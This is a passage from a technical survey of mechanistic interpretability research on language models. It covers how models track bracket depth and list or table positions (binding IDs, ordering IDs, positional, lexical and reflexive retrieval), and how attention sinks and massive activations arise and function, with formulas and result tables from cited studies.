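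They concluded that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones. To test this, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from zero to about 100 per cent on both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100 per cent on all four tasks, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets, an exception they could not explain. Strengthening neurons had little effect in the smaller models.

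The same heads were strengthened for every prompt, and accuracy on one and two brackets stayed near-perfect, so the change did not simply favour longer tokens. It did little harm to general coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, strengthening 20 heads changed CodeLlama's score from 30.5 to 29.9 per cent, Pythia's from 10.4 to 11.0 and Llama2's from 11.6 to 17.1. Strengthening more heads slightly lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores.

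The heads also appear to duplicate one another's function. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100 per cent, so ablating only one set might have little effect.

Rai and colleagues did not remove the unreliable components, so the experiment shows that strengthening the reliable heads can correct the errors, but not that the unreliable components cause them. Within each task, the prompts differ only in a three-digit number, which helps explain why many scores are close to 0 or 100 per cent. None of the brackets in the unfinished code has closed, so the depth always equals the number of opening brackets and rises with the length of the code. A head could also choose correctly by counting "str" tokens. Prompts such as "print(str(len(x)", in which one bracket has already closed, would help show whether a head tracks depth or one of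 these other quantities.

It is also unclear where L30H0 gets its information. It attends mainly to the name of the first function still open. If that name is "print", the causal mask keeps later calls from changing the vector there, so information about depth would have to come from how the head divides its attention. Rai and colleagues studied only components that act directly on the output and did not look for a depth variable in earlier layers. None of these studies isolates a clean depth variable in a large model. The clearest candidate is the single entry in Gao and colleagues' small Python model, but it holds a proportion that falls as the text gets longer.

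## Which item in a list or table comes where

To answer a question about a list, a model has to find one particular token earlier in the text, as it does when choosing a closing bracket. Suppose the text is "Ann has the cup, Bob the coin, Carol the map. Who has the coin?" A model could find "Bob" in at least three ways. It could work out that the coin belongs to the second pair and retrieve the second person. It could look for the pair that contains the word "coin" and retrieve the person in it. Or it could follow a pointer to "Bob" that it stored at the token "coin" when it read the list.

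All three methods give the same answer, so correct answers don't show which one a model uses. Researchers have had to change the model's activations and see which item it names instead. The first method depends on a bookkeeping variable, an internal code for whether an item came first, second or third.

### Swapping the labels of two pairs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that give the country in whose capital each person lives, such as France for Alice and Thailand for Bob. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, which they call a binding ID. It does so by adding a vector for the label to the vector for the word. For a name $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$, the activations are

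$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

To find out where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples, so that the effects of particular names and countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the activations at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second, which should swap the labels but leave the countries in place. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer, after correcting for its bias towards some answers.

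| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Swapping only one set of labels reversed the answers. Swapping both sets restored the original answers, because Alice and France had matching labels again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

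The labels are largely independent of the subject. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 80 per cent with labels from a task about fruits and 71 per cent with labels from one about coloured shapes, compared with 88 per cent with labels from the same task and about 31 per cent with random vectors. The answers also barely changed when the researchers altered the rotary embeddings so that the two names in effect exchanged places, which shows that the labels are not token positions. The researchers also found a question-answering format in which the model linked the words by a method other than binding IDs.

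### First, second and third

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the code Llama-2-7B uses to mark which words belong together also records their order. Unordered labels, such as colours, would be enough to mark which words belong together. They gave the model lists of seven objects in seven boxes and applied principal component analysis to the activations at the box named in the question. In the middle layers, the activations run in order from the first box to the last along a direction, and the paper calls the position along it an ordering ID.

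They then asked about the first box and moved its activation along this direction in equal steps. In one text the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The model answered "coffee" without any change, and after one to six steps it answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The answers followed the order of the list, except that "map" was repeated and "coat" was skipped. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list occupies a range of values, so a step may stop short of the next range or jump over it.

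The ordering ID could have just reflected token position, since later boxes also come at later tokens. The researchers therefore put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which moves every box to a later token without changing the order. The position along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. The ordering IDs of objects also correlated with those of their boxes, and only slightly less when the text mentioned the objects and boxes without saying that any object was in any box. The ordering ID therefore mainly records the order of the items, and the model can use it to match objects with boxes. The study examined only the activations in the question, so it doesn't show how the items in the list get their ordering IDs.

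### Looking back with a pointer

An attention head can match order codes the way boundary heads match a character count with a line width. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) summarises how earlier researchers think this works. While reading a list, the model gathers information about a whole group at the group's last token, so "coin" also carries information about Bob. Later, the end of the question holds a pointer, such as "second". A head compares this pointer with the addresses stored in the list and copies the content from the matching token. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2025) named this pattern a lookback and describes it in lists of two or three groups.

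The same kind of match can also use content. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolated two subspaces in the queries and keys of attention heads, one for order and one for the identity of the queried word. The identity subspace has more dimensions, which is unsurprising because a model has to distinguish far more words than places in a list.

### Facts rather than names

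The order code seems to count facts rather than names. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) used sentences such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each of three models, when the question was about someone in Carol's position, the activation at the end of the prompt was closer to the average for second facts than to the average for third facts in at least 96 per cent of cases.

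Zhou also showed that this code works in new texts. He measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changed when the question moved from one fact to another, and averaged the change over many lists:

$$v^{p \to p'} = \text{average of } \left[h(\text{question about fact } p') - h(\text{question about fact } p)\right]$$

He then added this vector to the activation for a question about fact $p$ in a list with different names and objects. Suppose the list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Adding $v^{1 \to 2}$ to the question about Petra should produce the answer "amaranth". In a second experiment, he replaced the whole activation with one from another text. If the question in that text was about the third fact, the model should answer with the third fact in its own list. The table shows how often each method produced the expected answer in lists of four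 facts.

| Model | Adding the average change | Replacing the whole activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 51% |

Random vectors of the same length worked in at most 0.01 per cent of cases. In the second experiment, the model rarely gave the other text's answer, so the copied activation mainly encoded a position in the list. The figures are lower for Llama, perhaps because order is only part of what that model uses, or because an average taken from other texts captures its code for order less well.

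The order code develops during training. Zhou examined saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, and found that its activations were initially organised by the person in the question. By 42 billion tokens of training, they were organised by order of mention, although the model did not yet answer reliably.

### Three mechanisms in long lists

Most of this evidence comes from short lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They built pairs of texts for which the three methods predict different answers.

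| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| List | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the activation at the end of the second question and patched it into the run on the original text, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. If the activation holds the place "second", the model should answer "jam", because Joe's jam is second in the original list. They call this the positional mechanism. If the activation holds the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which they call the lexical mechanism. If it holds a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie", which they call the reflexive mechanism.

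In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined nearly all the answers when the patched place was first or last in the list, but only about 20 per cent when it was in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the patched place, so the order code was still present there but imprecise. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

The other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, contribute more in the middle of the list, and the causal mask partly determines which of them the model uses. "Tea" comes after "Tim", so the token "tea" can carry Tim's name. For "What does Tim love?", a head can use the lexical mechanism, attending to the token marked "Tim" and copying "tea". This doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because the causal mask keeps information about later words out of the vector at "Tim". The model uses the reflexive mechanism instead: "tea"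 gets a pointer to "Tim" as the model reads the list, and the model retrieves that pointer to answer the question. As expected, the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism was stronger when it came first.

A simpler explanation for the reflexive mechanism result could be that the patched activation already holds the answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched at the usual layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier activation therefore held a pointer that works only if its target is in the text, while the later one held the word itself.

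### How the mechanisms combine

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score of each group $i$. Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$. Its width $\sigma$ varies with the place in the list, so the curve can be narrow at the ends and wide in the middle. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group.

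A blurred order code can still help if another mechanism sharpens it. Suppose the positional term gives group 10 a score of 2, gives groups 9 and 11 a score of 1.8 each, and rules out the rest. After a softmax, group 10 has a probability of only 0.38. If the lexical mechanism adds 3 to group 10, its probability rises to 0.92.

The researchers fitted the formula to the average results of patching in Gemma-2-2B and tested it on held-out combinations of places. The table shows how closely several versions of the formula matched the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. The columns give the answer's place within its group of three words.

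| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A version that relies on exact position alone does worse than giving every group the same probability. The patching experiment makes the three mechanisms disagree, whereas in unaltered text they all point to the same group, so this result doesn't show how often the model would be wrong on ordinary text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, Gemma consistently chose the group they agreed on.

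### Why the middle of a list is harder

Models track order less reliably in the middle of a list because the codes for neighbouring places overlap. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained classifiers to read a group's place from the activations. The classifiers identified the first and last groups easily but confused the middle ones, especially in longer lists. Feng and Steinhardt had seen a similar effect with two pairs, where accuracy dropped towards 50 per cent when the two labels were too close together.

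Zhou's calculation shows how spacing affects errors. If the model retrieves the fact with the nearest code, and random noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, the chance that the noise carries the activation past the midpoint to a neighbour at distance $d$ is

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. At a distance of $4\sigma$ the chance is about 2 per cent, and at a distance of $\sigma$ it is about 31 per cent. Zhou found that the code for the first fact is the easiest to reach and that later codes crowd together.

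*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a different method, which automatically sorts inputs by whether a proposed mechanism explains them. The positional mechanism explained groups at the ends of a list well and those in the middle much less well. The study also used Gemma-2-2B on one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tasks, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds in other models.

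Long texts weaken the order code further. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. In Gemma-2-2B, the order code almost disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first, and the lexical mechanism also weakened. They suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long prompts, an effect known as "lost in the middle". They did not test whether strengthening either mechanism would reduce the effect.

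How much a model relies on each mechanism also depends on its training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text relied mainly on position in lists of up to eight objects. Models trained on both images and text matched the content instead, even when the question contained only text. Matching by content has an advantage in long lists because it doesn't require a separate code for every position.

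### Rows and columns

Locating a cell in a table takes two indices, a row and a column. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a similar arrangement in how models represent ordinary sentences. Suppose a text says where Sean was born and where he lives, then does the same for Jose. The city where Jose lives has a person index of 2 and a relation index of 2. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, a few dimensions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly from the activations at the city names. Plotted in two dimensions, the activations formed a rough grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

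The researchers then moved a city's activation across this grid and asked the question that city answered. The city's score was highest within its own cell and fell gradually outside it. Changing the relation index in the question, for example from "born in" to "lives in", lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer expected for the new relation.

The second axis reflects more than order, since relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had activations that lay close together. The texts came from templates and another language model, so they are more regular than most human writing.

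In a Markdown table, vertical bars separate the cells and each row starts on a new line. A model could find the column by counting bars since the last newline and the row by counting lines since the start of the table. Using 20 synthetic tables, Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active at the bars and specialise in particular rows or columns. They also trained probes for the row and column indices on a set of larger tables. The probes showed ringing, and in three dimensions each index followed a curve like the seam of a baseball, as character counts do. The researchers report no interventions on these features, so it is unclear whether the model uses the indices to predict what goes in a cell.

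### Numbers written in the text

Each item in a numbered list is labeled with its place, so to write the next number after "3.", a model only needs to find the 3 and produce its successor. *Successor Heads* (Gould et al., 2023) describes attention heads that take a token from an ordered series and raise the score of the next one, such as "4" for "3" or "Tuesday" for "Monday".

A successor head increments the written numeral, regardless of how many items have appeared so far. If a list starts "7. Ann, 8. Bob", the next numeral is 9, although the next item is the third. An unnumbered list has no numerals to increment, so the model needs an internal index to find the third item by position.

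In most numbered lists, an item's numeral matches the model's internal index, so a probe trained on such lists might read either one. This is true of the lists that Qwen3-8B wrote while counting records. Lists that start at 7 or skip a number would separate the two.

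## How attention sinks and massive activations form

Attention sinks and massive activations hardly change with the text, unlike counts, depths and order codes. In Llama-2-7B, the same two entries of the residual stream take nearly the same huge values at the first token of almost any text. From the third layer on, most attention goes to the tokens with these values.

### Two discoveries

Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks in 2023, after finding that language models attend heavily to the first token regardless of its meaning. According to *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026), Xiao and colleagues' work showed that a model can keep generating text beyond its training length if it keeps the sink tokens in memory.

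Sun, Canziani and colleagues count a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 per cent of the head's attention on average. In a 7-billion-parameter model they trained, 46 per cent of the heads had a sink.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named massive activations and defined them as activations whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, a short text produced about 40,000 activations, with a median of 0.2 and a maximum of 2,622. At most four were massive, and they occurred in two channels (entries of each token's vector) at the first token and the first full stop or newline.

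Llama-2-13B has massive activations only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they reach 7,100 and also occur at words such as "and" and "of". The values of massive activations vary little between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest one in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, unlike the previously known outlier features, which are channels with large values at many tokens. In the two Llama models that Sun, Chen and colleagues checked, no outlier feature shared a channel with a massive activation.

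### How a value becomes huge

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the process step by step, mainly in Llama-2-7B. Since the first token attends only to itself, the attention block at that position reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x_1) = \left(\sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\right) x_1$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token's normalised vector and the sum runs over the heads. The same matrix applies in every prompt, and it turns the token's vector towards one direction, $s$.

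An MLP in an early layer then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. In Llama models, the MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. At the tokens that develop massive activations in Llama-2-7B, SiLU changes its input only slightly. If we ignore that change, every output entry is a sum of products of two linear functions of $x$. For channel $k$, it has the form

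$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx x^\top S_k\, x \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2,$$

where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights. The second approximation holds for the few channels that become massive. In those channels, $S_k$ has one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ far larger than the rest, and $s$ is its eigenvector, with length 1. Normalisation gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so $s \cdot x = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The output is therefore

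$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta.$$

(The paper's last printed line has $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ instead of its square, which doesn't follow from the line before.)

Because the cosine is squared, even a moderate alignment with $s$ produces a large output. In Llama-2-7B, where $d = 4096$, a token vector with a cosine of 0.5 with $s$ gives an output of $1024\,\lambda_k$. A vector in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 and gives only $\lambda_k$.

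The massive channels share almost the same direction $s$, so they become large together, in proportions set by their eigenvalues. The four largest activations in Llama-2-7B (2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477) fit this well. If the first two belong to one token and the last two to the other, the ratios within each pair are 1.69 and 1.68.

In Llama-2-7B, the amplification happens in the MLP of layer 2. The huge values stay in the residual stream because the middle layers change the channels that hold them by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The MLP of layer 31, the second to last, then cancels them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the values appear in layer 7 and the last two layers cancel them.

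The quadratic amplifier explains why the values jump within one layer, but models can produce massive activations without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of their own model with different MLPs. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard version, 688 when a single linear layer replaced each MLP, and 637 when attention layers replaced the MLPs. In these two variants, the values built up gradually over several layers.

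### From a huge value to an attention sink

Before each attention block, normalisation gives the vectors of different massive tokens almost the same entries. The table shows the normalised values of the four activations from Llama-2-7B, paired as above and calculated without the small entries, which hardly affect the result.

| | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 2,622 and 1,547 | 55.1 and 32.5 |
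| The other token | 802 and 477 | 55.0 and 32.7 |

One token's activations are more than three times as large as the other's, but normalisation reduces the difference to less than 1 per cent. It also shrinks the ordinary entries to almost zero, so little information about the token's identity remains. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of massive tokens pointed in varied directions before the amplifying layer and in nearly identical directions after it.

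A head computes its keys from these normalised vectors, so all massive tokens have nearly the same key, whatever the prompt. The head can then learn queries that match this key better than they match ordinary ones. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed that the scores of ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while those of massive tokens were slightly positive. Even a modest gap can give one token most of the attention. If the first token scores 1 and each of 99 other tokens scores −4, the softmax gives the first token 60 per cent of the attention.

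Not every head forms a sink. In heads without one, the queries are no closer to the massive tokens' key than to ordinary keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of one head of each kind, though t-SNE can distort distances. Their training experiments give stronger evidence that a sink requires its key to be separate from ordinary keys. If so, heads with more dimensions should form sinks more easily. The share of heads with a sink rose steadily from 4 to 46 per cent as they raised the number of dimensions per head from 8 to 128.

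Once the normalised vector is nearly constant, larger activations should make little further difference. Consistent with this, turning off weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell to 34 per cent.

### First tokens and full stops

Almost any token develops massive activations if it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-2-7B, 99.65 per cent of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations. The lowest share was 98.4 per cent, in two Qwen2.5 models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters, whose embeddings had probably changed little during training. Tokens that developed massive activations at the start rarely did so at later positions, so the cause is the position and not the token's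 meaning.

Full stops and newlines reach the same state in a slightly different way. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the learned scale factors that the model applies after normalising, which makes their vectors unusually large. In early heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, whatever came before them. This puts them in almost the same situation as the first token, which can attend only to itself, and roughly the same fixed matrix turns them towards $s$.

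This route doesn't by itself explain why Llama-2-7B has massive activations only at the first full stop or newline. Every full stop has the same embedding, so later ones should also attend to themselves.

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that training favours these tokens because the first token is visible from every position and a full stop carries little meaning that a huge value could overwrite. The delay of a few layers might give the model time to copy a token's meaning elsewhere first. These suggestions are plausible, but the researchers did not test them.

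### One layer, and the scale factors inside it

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also find that massive activations arise in an early MLP. They say the activations start in a single layer in every model, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that two layers contribute in Qwen2.5-7B.

Their main addition concerns the scale factors, the learned numbers by which the model multiplies a vector's entries after dividing the vector by its length. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is concentrated in the entries with the largest factors, so it enters the MLP much larger than the other tokens' vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues absorb the scale factors into the MLP's weights, so their formula includes this effect but doesn't show it separately.

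Shi and colleagues then removed each part of the layer in turn. Without the normalisation step, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the MLP, the first token still developed large values in the middle layers, but these faded in later layers. The MLP is therefore the main source, although other layers must be able to produce some of the effect.

They also conclude that sinks are a consequence of massive activations rather than of the softmax. Two results count against this as a general rule. In Qwen3-4B, a sink is already present in the attention block of layer 7, which runs before that layer's MLP. Shi and colleagues attribute this sink to a direction that had already formed in the residual stream, which means the massive activation itself wasn't necessary. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with extra normalisation, its largest activation was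 only 92, but 42 per cent of its heads still had a sink.

### A single gating channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the quadratic account's assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. They measured SiLU's input and output at the first token of random five-token texts in six models. If the assumption held, the cosine between input and output and the ratio of their lengths would both be close to 1.

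| Model | Cosine | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues judge that only Llama-2-7B roughly meets the condition. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had demonstrated it on that model and said that other models differ in the details. The measurements therefore limit how far the derivation applies, but they don't contradict the finding that an early MLP produces the huge values.

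The output can also grow with the square of the input when SiLU is far from the identity function. Suppose two hidden units receive gate inputs of 5 and −5. SiLU returns about 4.97 and −0.03, so the cosine similarity between its inputs and outputs is only 0.71. But if the whole input doubles, the first unit's gate value and the value it multiplies both roughly double, so their product grows about fourfold. The second unit's output stays close to zero.

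The new account relies on this behaviour. One channel of the MLP's input, always the same one in a given model, controls whether massive activations appear. If its value is $c$ and $c$ is large, then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx c^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, \omega_j,$$

where $\omega_j$ is the direction in which hidden unit $j$ writes and $\alpha_j$ is a strength calculated from the weights. The strength is zero for units that a large $c$ closes. In some models, including both Qwen models, the channel has to be strongly negative instead.

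In Llama-3.2-1B, the controlling channel is number 894. In one example its value was 8.8 at the first token, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. A single hidden unit in the MLP accounts for almost the whole sum, and its output direction is concentrated in the massive channels. To test the channel's role, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random vectors. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest entry to channel 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other channels.

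A single channel is a special case of the direction $s$. If $s$ lies mostly along one channel's axis, $(s \cdot x)^2$ is roughly the square of that channel's value. The two accounts agree on the squaring and on the early MLP, but differ mainly in how they treat SiLU.

The channel's effect on attention is less clear. In ten ordinary sentences, Mao and colleagues replaced the channel's value at the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The average was 0.89 with the original value and stayed there for every replacement down to −2.5. It fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Ordinary tokens have values around zero in this channel, so giving the first token an ordinary value did not weaken the sink. Either the token's other channels were enough to trigger the massive activation, or the sink didn't depend on that activation. The remaining 0.46 is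 also hard to interpret, because early tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, even attention would give the first token an average of 0.29.

### Why training produces them

These accounts describe how a trained model computes a massive activation, but not why training leads to one. Chen and colleagues look for the reason in the gradients, the derivatives that tell the training program how to adjust the network. The program calculates them by working backwards from the loss, and attention weights carry them from later tokens to earlier ones:

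$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{t,s}\, g_t$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v_s$ is the value at token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output at position $t$. Suppose 2,000 positions each give the first token a weight of 0.6. If the gradients at those positions all equaled $g$, the first token's value would receive a gradient of $1200\,g$. A token that gets a weight of 0.01 from each of 50 positions would receive $0.5\,g$. Real gradients partly cancel, but Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. They call this a gradient sink.

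A large activation reduces this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. Normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square, so it also divides the gradient by at least that number, apart from the learned scale factors. The number is about 48 for the larger pair of activations in Llama-2-7B. Chen and colleagues therefore think that massive activations form in response to sinks and keep training stable.

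If so, weakening the gradient in some other way should make massive activations unnecessary. They trained models in which every value is multiplied by

$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C},$$

where $C$ is a positive number that the model learns for each head. Sink tokens usually have small values, so the factor reduces their gradients most. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank considerably while the sinks remained, and a model with 1 billion parameters gave similar results.

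This change also makes the values themselves smaller, which could have been the real cause. In a second version of the smaller model, the researchers altered only the gradients and left the forward computation unchanged. Massive activations shrank again, so gradients influence whether they form.

It is less certain that massive activations form to regulate gradients. Training lowers the loss and has no separate objective for keeping gradients small, so the account is incomplete without a reason why the weights move towards larger activations. Chen and colleagues accept that the data, the optimiser and numerical precision may also contribute, and they tested only small models of one general design.

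In their account, sinks lead to massive activations, while Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations lead to sinks. Both could be right about different stages. Sinks that form early in training could encourage large activations, which the finished model then uses to direct attention to the same tokens.

### Repeating one word

A model's method for recognising the first token fails if a text repeats one word many times. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that chat models asked to repeat a word eventually stopped and produced unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

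In Llama-2, the model studied in most detail, the first attention layer separates the first token's vector from all the others so cleanly that a single neuron can distinguish them. A neuron in the next layer responds to this difference and adds the huge values.

The first attention layer recognises the first token by what it attends to, which is only itself. A long run of copies produces almost the same result. Suppose a five-token instruction comes before $n$ copies of "poem", and a head at the last copy spreads its attention evenly. Its output is

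$$\frac{5}{n+5}\,\bar v_{\text{instruction}} + \frac{n}{n+5}\,v_{\text{poem}},$$

where $\bar v_{\text{instruction}}$ is the instruction's average value. With five copies, the instruction supplies half of the output, but with 495 it supplies 1 per cent. What remains is the value of "poem", exactly what the head would return if "poem" were the only token in the text. Rotary embeddings don't help, because any weighted average of identical values is the same. Yona and colleagues proved that this convergence carries through the whole transformer as the number of copies grows.

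Real models come close to this limit within their normal context length. After 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", the output of Llama-2's first attention layer was close to its output for the word alone. With more copies, the vectors after the next layer grew almost as large as the vector of the start-of-text marker. The repeated tokens then attracted about as much attention as the first token normally does.

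Setting the responsible neuron's output to zero shrank the vectors of both the opening marker and the repeated words, so the two share a cause. A token receives nearly the same output from attention whether it comes first, attends mainly to itself, or follows hundreds of copies of itself, because in each case it gets back little except its own value. This also fits Sun, Canziani and colleagues' account of full stops.

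Yona and colleagues also created sinks with groups of similar but not identical tokens, which a filter that catches only repeated words would miss. They also report that a correction aimed at this mechanism stopped the breakdown without harming the model's performance on other tasks. This is the most direct evidence that the extra sinks cause the unrelated text, since the neuron experiment explains only the large vectors.

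## What attention sinks and massive activations do

An attention sink allows a head to add almost nothing to the residual stream. Although a head's attention weights must sum to one, it can put most of its weight on a token with a very small value vector. The first token usually has one, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found. If the sink token $s$ has a value of zero and receives a share $a_s$ of the attention, the head's output is

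$$\sum_j a_j v_j = (1 - a_s) \sum_{j \ne s} \frac{a_j}{1 - a_s}\, v_j.$$

The sum on the right is the output the head would have without the sink, so the sink multiplies that output by $1 - a_s$. If the sink receives 95 per cent of the attention, 5 per cent of the output remains.

A common explanation is that sinks switch off heads that have nothing useful to fetch. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. If this explanation is right, sinks should disappear once a model has another way to reduce its heads' output.

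A head that usually attends to a sink may still be useful. The apostrophe head gives the first token most of its attention on average, because few tokens follow an apostrophe. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed heads one at a time from models that process several kinds of media. Among heads with similarly strong sinks, removing some improved performance and removing others made it worse. The paper suggests that the sink's value vector carries useful information, but some of these heads may instead do important work only rarely.

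### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also stop tokens from mixing too much. Every attention layer blends information from earlier positions into later ones, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar. If sinks take 80 per cent of the attention in every head, one token's influence on another falls to a fifth through a single layer and to 0.8 per cent along a path through three attention layers.

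This theory predicts that larger models and longer contexts need more sinks, and that a change to one word spreads further without sinks. Barbero and colleagues found that larger Llama 3.1 models have a higher share of sink heads, and that models trained on longer contexts have more sinks. In Gemma 7B, changing a word affected other tokens' vectors more when the start-of-text marker was missing.

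The Gemma result doesn't favour this theory over the first one, since any sink that reduces the output of attention heads will also limit mixing. The comparison between model sizes is also indirect evidence, because large models differ from small ones in more than how much they need to limit mixing. The two theories describe the same operation and differ mainly in why training favours it.

### A constant or a scale

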